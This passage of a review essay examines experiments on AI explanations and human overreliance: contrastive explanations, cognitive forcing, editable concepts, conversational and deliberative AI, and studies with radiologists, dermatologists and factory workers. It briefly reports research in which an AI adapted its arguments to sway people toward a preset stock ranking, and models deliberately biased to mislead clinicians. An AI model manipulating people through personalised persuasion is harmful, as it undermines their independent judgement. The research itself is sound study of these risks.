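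Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the two-sided group rejected seven more of them than the answer-only group. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to +21 percentage points for that difference, and from −3 to +17 for the difference in overall accuracy.

The arguments themselves are also a problem, because the second model had to write a case against every answer, including the correct ones. In the paper's worked example, R1 solved an integral correctly. The case against its solution lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identifies none that R1 made. The same doubts could apply to almost any integral.

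Participants were poor at judging which explanations helped them. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. They rated only 56.5% of the actual traces as helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they didn't find the trace helpful.

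### The answer a person would have given

Designers of contrastive explanations could ask people which alternative they have in mind, but people tend to dislike the extra step. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) predicted the alternative instead.

Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A model trained on other people's unaided choices predicted that many would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates. A program then compared how well the two exercises suited Natalie's goals, preferences and fitness, and GPT-4 turned the differences into a short text. The resulting explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates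 does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation instead listed everything in favour of pilates.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with one kind of help, and then five more alone, which tested what they had learned. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| | Accuracy during the 14 questions | Wrong recommendations followed | Later accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
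| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrast with a predicted answer improved later decisions made without the AI, but not decisions made with it. The eight-point advantage over the ordinary explanation was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of five. The test came straight after the practice, so it's unknown whether the skill would last. When the contrast was with a randomly chosen exercise, later accuracy was 41%. This suggests that the choice of alternative matters, though the difference from the predicted one was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09).

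The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. That could make learning from the AI look better than it was, although it shouldn't favour one explanation over another.

The experiment also gave contrastive explanations little chance to expose the AI's mistakes. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made it recommend the wrong answer people were most likely to give and compared that with the next most likely wrong answer. The explanation therefore favoured the more plausible of two wrong answers. If the predicted human answer had sometimes been right, the comparison could have drawn attention to the correct answer.

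People who saw the predicted contrast felt freer in their choices than people who saw ordinary explanations. They also felt freer and more competent than people who had to answer first and then read why the AI's choice was better. But people don't always prefer contrasts. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, such as a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall, and ratings varied with the scenario and the reader.

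### Reasons the reader would recognise

People select the reasons that matter to their listener, but software that highlights the ten most influential words may mark words like "this" and "to". In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to filter out such words.

Researchers asked people to mark which words mattered for judging whether ten film reviews were positive or negative. A small model trained on those marks predicted which words people would find relevant in other reviews. The display greyed out the other highlighted words, so readers could still see that those words had influenced the AI.

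The greying out could help people catch mistakes if the AI's errors tend to rest on irrelevant words. With the greying out, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% for reviews the AI misjudged, but only from 77.7% to 79.2% for reviews it judged correctly.

In the first study, each of the 118 participants judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the AI had got wrong. Some participants had marked the relevant words themselves. Selective highlights made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance. The researchers suspected that the sample of reviews explained this result, because mistakes were concentrated on two of the 20.

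The second study had 161 participants and used marks made by people in the first study. Some participants judged the same 20 reviews, and again the selective highlights had no significant effect. The others judged reviews drawn at random, and their accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary highlights to 81.8% with selective ones. With selective highlights, they followed wrong recommendations 31.5% of the time instead of 44.4%. The reported figures imply that they also followed slightly more correct recommendations, about 95% compared with 94%.

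Random reviews are better evidence about reviews in general, so the positive result deserves more weight than the null ones. But it comes from a single comparison of about 80 people. Everyone saw highlights of some kind, so it doesn't show that selective highlights are better than none.

The design also assumes that people know which words matter. That is reasonable for film reviews, but people can barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so the greyed-out words might be the ones they most need to see. ILIV-SHAP instead highlights what people have missed.

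### Making people think first

Even a good explanation doesn't help people who don't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, for example with checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

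The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary conditions, its recommendation and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

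| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting the AI's mistakes, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Based on these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time.

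The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether people benefited from extra time, from having to ask, or from committing to an answer. Committing to an answer seems less likely to be the reason, because participants in the 2025 exercise experiment who answered first followed 59% of wrong recommendations, about the same as those who saw ordinary explanations straight away. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why the person's own answer was worse may have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first.

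The 2021 paper also describes a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance the most got the worst ratings, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64, on a five-point scale) but no more mentally demanding. They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though the differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, but this may reflect differences between people more than differences between designs.

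Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole task, including the substitute, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Evidence with no recommendation

In 2023 Miller proposed evaluative AI, which gives no recommendation. The person considers the possible answers, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each. With no answer to copy, the person has to weigh the evidence, including any against the option they favour.

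The drawback is that the person also loses the option of deferring to a more accurate AI. If someone is right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right 95% of the time, the evidence would have to raise their accuracy by 25 percentage points to match what they could get by copying the AI's answers.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a later version in which people can revise their ideas and see how the evidence fits each one. They think this avoids the irritation people feel when an AI simply criticises their decision. They also cite Gajos and Mamykina, who found that people didn't improve their skills when explanations came with recommendations.

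The closest evidence about the effect on decisions comes from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Quotations without a verdict helped at first but made no significant difference in a later round. However, those quotations weren't arranged as cases for and against each answer.

### Two answers, or parts of a question

A designer could keep the AI's advice without pushing a single answer by showing its top two answers. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the top two was no better than showing a confidence score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar design on a much wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

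The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people working alone. The researchers tested their two forms of help only on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, individuals scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The model scored 37.7%.

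Most of the improvement came from questions the model answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. The pair of answers therefore seems to have worked much like a single recommendation. No group saw only the top answer, so the experiment can't show whether the second one helped.

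The candidates helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, some people accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort.

The other form of help split each question into about nine smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered them all, people supplied answers where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results. This should direct people's effort to where the AI is weakest. It seemed to help with questions about long texts and with web searches, but overall accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below that of people working alone.

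People working alone got some of the 17 questions about deception right, but with the split questions the score was zero. GPT-5-mini's split questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues describe this result in one place as a gain of zero points, which understates the failure.

Even perfect help could have improved the final results only to a limited extent, because the model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the main test questions. When the researchers let people decide some of the cases where the model was unsure, accuracy rose from 68.9% to at most 69.3%.

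### Six additions to the same advice

These experiments used different tasks, which makes their designs hard to compare. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs on one task, choosing meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's answer, and with one addition to that answer. The additions were:

- a written explanation
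- a picture marking what the AI had focused on
- confidence scores for the AI and the participant
- a request to state one's own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI to prompt reflection
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past accuracy

Seeing the AI's answer alone led people to correct 219 answers but also to abandon 156 that had been right, so accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%. The AI itself was right about 78% of the time.

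The paper reports the additions' effects inconsistently. According to its abstract, written explanations improved accuracy, but one part of the results attributes the improvement to the pictures. The text also attributes a significant fall in trust to the reflective questions, while a table attributes it to the chart. Confidence scores are the only addition the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy (*p* = 0.004).

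Even that result is uncertain, because each design had only 18 participants and no group got a third attempt with nothing added. Some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question again. The result does fit Bansal's finding that a confidence score is hard to improve on.

The table below summarizes the designs. Each figure compares a design with a different alternative on a different task, so the designs can't be ranked by effect size.

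| Design | Intended effect | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against, compared with the answer alone | Show weaknesses as well as strengths | Accepted 68%, up from 60% | Rejected 53%, up from 46%; could be chance | Up to 500 words to read |
| Contrast with a likely human answer, compared with an ordinary explanation | Correct what people overlook | Not reported separately; overall accuracy about the same | Followed 58% in both cases | Needs data on people's unaided choices |
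| Selective highlights, compared with all highlights | Remove distracting reasons | Followed about 95%, compared with 94% | Followed 32%, down from 44%; no significant change in the fixed sample | People must first mark relevant words |
| Cognitive forcing, compared with immediate advice | Make people think before accepting | About 67% correct, down from 72% | 27% correct, up from 8% | Feels more complex; may take longer |
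| Quotations without a verdict, compared with no help | Leave the judgement to the person | 79% correct, up from 71% | 64% correct, compared with 62%; could be chance | More work, and no answer to defer to |
| Two candidate answers, compared with no help | Make people consider an alternative | Accuracy up 17 points | Accuracy up 5 points; could be chance | Wrong candidates can distract |
| Split questions, compared with no help | Direct effort to the AI's weak points | Not reported separately; overall accuracy 26%, compared with 28% | Not reported separately | Can lose sight of the original question |
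| Confidence scores, compared with the AI's answer alone | Show when to doubt the AI | Reported as followed more | Reported as followed less | No significant rise in perceived complexity |

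## Does it help if the person can answer back?

In nearly all of these designs, the AI presents something and the person reads it. If explaining is a kind of communication, a display that nobody can reply to is a poor example of it. A loan officer who doesn't understand a highlighted figure can't ask about it. If the AI has counted one loan twice, she can overrule it, but she can't find out what it would recommend with the loan counted once. If she knows that the applicant starts a better job next month, she can't add that to the AI's calculation.

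People who can reply to an AI can question it, correct it or tell it a fact it lacks. Replying also makes them work out what they think, which might improve their decisions even if the AI ignored the reply. Most experiments mix several of these benefits. So far, being able to correct the AI has helped a little on one task, and being able to question it has mostly made people follow it more. Arguing with the AI reduced overreliance in one small experiment, where the AI was right only half the time.

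### Correcting what the AI detected

A concept bottleneck model is an AI that people can correct partway through its work. One part of the model examines the input and decides which of a short list of named features, called concepts, are present. A much simpler part then classifies the input from that list alone, by adding up a weight for each concept. If *x* is a photograph, *g* the part that detects concepts and *f* the part that classifies, then

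answer = *f*(*g*(*x*))

A person who disagrees with the detected concepts can replace *g*(*x*) with a corrected list, and the model immediately recalculates the answer. Suppose the model misses the stripes on a bird's chest and names the wrong species. The person can switch on "striped chest" and see whether the species changes. If it doesn't, missing the stripes didn't affect the answer.

The list of concepts faithfully explains the model's final step, because that step has no other input. It doesn't show why the model missed the stripes. People also can't enter anything outside the list, so a birdwatcher who heard the bird sing can't add the song as evidence.

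Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models in two studies. In one, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. In the other, 363 people sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Each model used six concepts, such as a white throat for the sparrows and time pressure for the emails. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

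Participants had either no help, the model's answer (the label), the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts they could switch on and off. The table shows their accuracy on the sparrows. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, so rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
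| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| Editable concepts, excluding people who never edited | 86% | 91% | 65% |

People who could edit the concepts scored higher than both unaided people and the model alone, which scored 80%. But people who could only look at the concepts did almost as well, and neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label. When the model was wrong, people with any kind of AI help seem to have done worse than people without it, although those differences could be due to chance.

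Thirty of the 86 people who could edit the concepts (35%) never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly higher than that of the label-only group (*p* = 0.049). These figures imply that the 30 scored about 77%. They may have done worse because they didn't edit, or because they were less careful, and the label-only group still includes people like that.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this risk of self-selection but argue that it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. That is reasonable, but being careful may help more with sparrows than with emails. A second look can settle whether the chest in a photograph is striped, but may not settle whether an email conveys time pressure.

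Another exclusion probably biased the comparison against the editable concepts. In the sparrow study, the researchers removed 38 people from the label-only group for failing attention checks, but only 9 from the editable group. The remaining label-only participants may therefore have been more careful.

On emails, people scored 76% alone, 81% with the label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. The three kinds of AI help did not differ significantly overall. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). So the concepts may have helped people notice the model's mistakes, but editing them showed no sign of helping further.

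People's edits were also less accurate on emails. They changed 22% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 9% of those it had detected correctly, compared with 33% and 5% for sparrows. This fits Bogani and colleagues' view that editing works best when people can easily see whether a concept is present. But even with sparrows, people left two-thirds of the concepts the model had got wrong unchanged.

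### Questioning the AI

The clearest benefit from asking questions appeared in an experiment where human experts secretly wrote the answers. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, 120 people tried to identify the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same labels to the same five pictures, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations. For example, one classifier might rely on a cat's head and body, and another partly on the background.

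After a first attempt at the test, half the participants chatted with what they believed was an AI, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations on their own. Then everyone took the test again.

| Correct choices | Before conversation | After conversation | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME explanations | 38% | 53% | 37% | 40% |
| Heatmaps (Grad-CAM) | 82% | 92% | 81% | 79% |

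Participants asked many basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is and how the explanation method works. This supports the paper's argument that explanations fail partly for lack of common ground. But participants had only the short descriptions on the screen, so a longer introduction might have helped them as much as being able to ask questions.

The researchers had also chosen pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so anyone who understood the explanations could find the best classifier. Nobody in this experiment had to decide whether a particular recommendation was right, and understanding its explanation isn't enough to settle that.

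He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether being able to ask questions helps people in a decision task. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone and named the three features that had influenced them most. They then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again.

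One group saw no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five tools that could show, for example, the most important features or what the AI would recommend if the applicant's details were different. Three more groups used the same tools through a chat. In the scripted chat, people chose questions from a menu. The tailored chat also brought up the features they had named. In the third chat, GPT-4 answered any question they typed.

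| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Tailored chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

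Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of explanation gave up more of their own correct answers than people with none, and those who chatted with GPT-4 gave up significantly more than those who used the dashboard. The exact percentages are uncertain, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations and the measure counts only those where the person's first answer was right.

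He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. One result fits this idea. The features that people in the GPT-4 group considered important matched the AI's ranking less closely than in the other explanation groups. They spent about an hour on the study, and their extra questions seem to have left them knowing less about how the AI decided.

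*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people were no more accurate after an exchange with a single AI arguing for one of two answers. Their accuracy was 51.25% before the exchange and 48.75% after it.

### Arguing with the AI

Questions let a person draw out more of the AI's reasoning, but they don't change the recommendation. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, 2024) built a system in which both the person and the AI can revise their judgments. They tested it on 153 people, who predicted whether a university would admit applicants to graduate study.

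The person first rates how much each part of the application, such as the grade average, raises or lowers the chance of admission. The AI then shows its own ratings, which come from a simple statistical model trained on other applications. A language model, GPT-3.5, points out where the two disagree and invites the person to argue or ask questions. It answers with statistics from the applications and scores the person's argument for qualities such as clarity, evidence and logic. The AI's new rating is

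[(1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × person's rating] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

where *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI thinks a grade average adds 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks it subtracts 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.4, the AI's rating falls from +13 to +7.

Answering back lets the person introduce facts the AI lacks. For instance, if an applicant took an unusually hard course, the person can argue that the grades deserve more credit. But the score measures how well someone argues, so a persuasive mistake can move the AI away from a correct rating. In a pilot, about a third of people's statements rested on experience or beliefs outside the data, which the statistical model couldn't check.

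Ma and colleagues compared this system with a conventional one, in which people made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with its ratings, and then decided.

| | Recommendation and ratings | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 65% | 47% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

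The discussion group was significantly more accurate and relied less on wrong recommendations, without rejecting significantly more right ones. However, each person decided only four cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI would be right about half the time. The AI was right on 80% of ordinary cases. If people followed and rejected its recommendations at the same rates on those cases, discussion would raise accuracy only from about 64% to 65%. If the AI were right more than about 86% of the time, discussion would lower accuracy.

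People in the discussion group may also have ignored the AI more. The median person moved their estimate 8.5% of the way towards the AI's, compared with 54% in the other group. Neither group was significantly more or less accurate than people working alone, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion made the AI useful. Discussion might only have stopped the AI's poor advice from making people's estimates worse.

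The conversations show that 15 of the 48 people in the discussion group noticed a real bias in the AI, which added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia. People in the other group saw the same ratings but had no chat in which to object, so nobody knows how many of them noticed the bias.

### When the AI asks the questions

Language models increasingly ask people what they want before giving advice. This should make the advice more suitable, because people know things about their needs that the model doesn't. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions change how people check the advice.

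The 180 participants each evaluated plans for three everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. Every plan had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the person hadn't yet stated. The AI first asked half the participants about their preferences for two of the parts. Each participant saw one correct plan and two that broke a requirement.

For example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The AI might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves. If they said yes, a flawed plan would recommend a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive. The plan followed their preference but broke the one-week requirement, which stayed on the screen throughout.

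| | No questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flaw in a part the AI had asked about | – | 60% |
| Flaw in a part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions checked less and accepted more plans, whether the plans were right or wrong. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly. One benefit was that they requested fewer changes based on their own preferences (in 11% of cases, down from 19%).

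The harm from answering questions seems to have been mostly limited to the parts of the plan the AI had asked about. When people could request changes, they correctly described the flaw in 23% of plans where it was in one of those parts and 37% where it was in the other part. People who had answered no questions did so in 38% of plans.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that something is settled once they have been asked about it, as they might when talking with another person. Or they may read a paragraph less critically when it fits their preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the parts the AI asked about were also the parts it had adapted to the person.

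Personalised arguments can influence people even when the advice stays the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. The share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI adapted its arguments to people's circumstances and values. Their ratings of its correctness and trustworthiness did not change detectably. No ranking was clearly correct, so people's decisions weren't necessarily worse, but the result shows that facts people share with an AI can make it more persuasive without adding any evidence.

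### Which part of the exchange makes the difference?

Of these experiments, only Bogani's isolates the benefit of correcting the AI. The groups with fixed and editable concepts saw the same information and differed only in whether they could change it. Being able to change it helped by one percentage point for sparrows and not at all for emails. The larger gain for sparrows appears only after excluding people who didn't edit, which breaks the random assignment.

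He's comparison of the dashboard with the scripted chat comes close to isolating the effect of conversation. Both groups had decided first and could use the same tools, and their accuracy was similar. The comparison with GPT-4 is less clear because people could ask anything but also read more fluent answers. Dashboard users could also choose which explanation to see, so none of these comparisons tests what happens when people can't ask for anything.

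The benefit of having to state one's own view is the hardest to isolate, because everyone in He's experiment did so before seeing the AI's advice. The tailored chat responded to the reasons people had given but worked no better than the scripted one, so addressing those reasons doesn't seem to have added much. Cognitive forcing experiments give some evidence that thinking first reduces overreliance, though it isn't clear that the reduction comes from stating an answer.

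Both of Ma's groups with AI help made a prediction first, so that step can't explain the difference between them. But only the discussion group rated every part of the application, and it spent seven times as long on each decision. Rating each part could have made people more careful, or more committed to their first opinion, before the discussion began. Researchers could test this by asking everyone to rate each part and letting only half discuss their ratings with the AI. If both halves did equally well, a short form would provide most of the benefit in much less than four minutes per decision.

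## Do the results hold for professionals in their own work?

Most of the people in these experiments were crowdworkers and students, often judging things they knew little about. A radiologist or factory inspector can test an explanation against years of practice, and may have information about the case that the AI lacks. Both should make explanations more useful. In the main experiments with professionals, accuracy was about one to eight percentage points higher when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Where the source of the gain is known, most of it came from following correct advice more often. Explanations clearly helped professionals catch the AI's mistakes in only one experiment, in a factory.

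### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the factory experiment. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They also had a picture of a faultless board to compare them with. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant a defect was likely. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

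In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Again, everyone saw the AI's score and some also saw a heatmap.

Because only 14% of the images showed a problem, a person who approved every image would be right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a problem, so that approving every image scores 50%.

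| | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards: AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – |
| Boards: score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Boards: score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| X-rays: AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | – | – |
| X-rays: score only | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
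| X-rays: score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps helped whether the AI was right or wrong, and workers took about five seconds per board either way. But judging by its scores, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. On those five, workers with heatmaps followed the wrong recommendation in 4 of 130 cases, and workers without them did so in 15 of 110. One especially clear heatmap could account for much of that difference. Most of the benefit came from following correct advice more often, which gave each worker about ten extra correct decisions, compared with half a decision from overruling more of the AI's mistakes.

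The radiologists gained only by raising fewer false alarms. They reported lesions in about 32% of clear X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them. They didn't find more lesions with heatmaps, and the share of the AI's mistakes they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. That fall is based on five images, and Senoner and colleagues don't report whether it was statistically significant. They write that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong advice, but this was true only in the factory.

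### A heatmap of the wrong part of the body

Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a glaring flaw, such as a lung disease diagnosis based on something outside the lungs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested almost exactly this case in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

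The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. They had the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged two cases without AI and then six with an AI's advice. In three of those six, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the age-biased model's heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density.

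The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The figures below combine that baseline with the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the harm. That is a little too strong, because the interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss. But even if heatmaps recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would have done better with no AI.

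Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that her team had expected clinicians to notice something was wrong with the model because the heatmaps were so obviously wrong. The clinicians may have missed it because they weren't sure what a heatmap means. Most of them treat patients and don't read scans for a living, so radiologists might have done better.

Another possible reason is that a patient may have pneumonia even if the argument for it is bad. Many 82-year-olds with failing lungs do have pneumonia, so a clinician who dismissed the heatmap still had to make the diagnosis. But this can't be the whole explanation, because these clinicians were right 73% of the time without the AI and could have ignored it. The biased advice mainly led them to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have.

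### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles by features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of these features. The explanation lists the detected features and outlines them on the picture, whereas a heatmap marks an area without showing what is wrong with it.

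In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures in three stages. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The last increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, though that difference was not significant either. Meanwhile, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%. In the last stage, clinicians also saw how certain the AI was, but they trusted its diagnoses just as much when its certainty was low.

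In the first stage, the clinicians had picked out features themselves. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians judging the same picture and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. The AI's reasons therefore resembled a dermatologist's about as closely as another dermatologist's would, but dermatologists often disagree about which features are present. If experts can't agree on whether a feature is there, naming it in familiar terms doesn't make the AI's reasons much easier to check.

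The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), used a more accurate AI and showed only its most confident explanation. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (*p* = 0.013), a gain of less than half a picture out of the 16 each person judged.

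Everyone judged the same pictures twice, always with the explanations second, so the second look could have produced some or all of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but looking again can help even someone who has forgotten the first look. A comparison group that saw the diagnoses without explanations both times would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

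The follow-up doesn't report accuracy when the AI was wrong. It reports that agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4% in 753 judgements with eye-tracking data. If the other judgements were similar, about 2.3 points of the 2.8-point gain in accuracy came from following the AI's correct diagnoses more often.

### Radiologists and a language model

Step-by-step reasoning gives a professional more to examine than a list of features. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, typing in each diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

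Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% without, so radiologists could have gained from the better advice even without reading the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In the cases GPT-4 got either right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, not a significant difference. In a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, accuracy was still higher with the reasoning (*p* = 0.016). The reasoning may well have helped, but by less than the headline figure.

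Spitzer and colleagues also say that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but it did so only compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a few words followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether those words were accurate. Those who saw the list followed GPT-4's first choice 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 on its own did better than any group of radiologists.

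### Quotations from a court file

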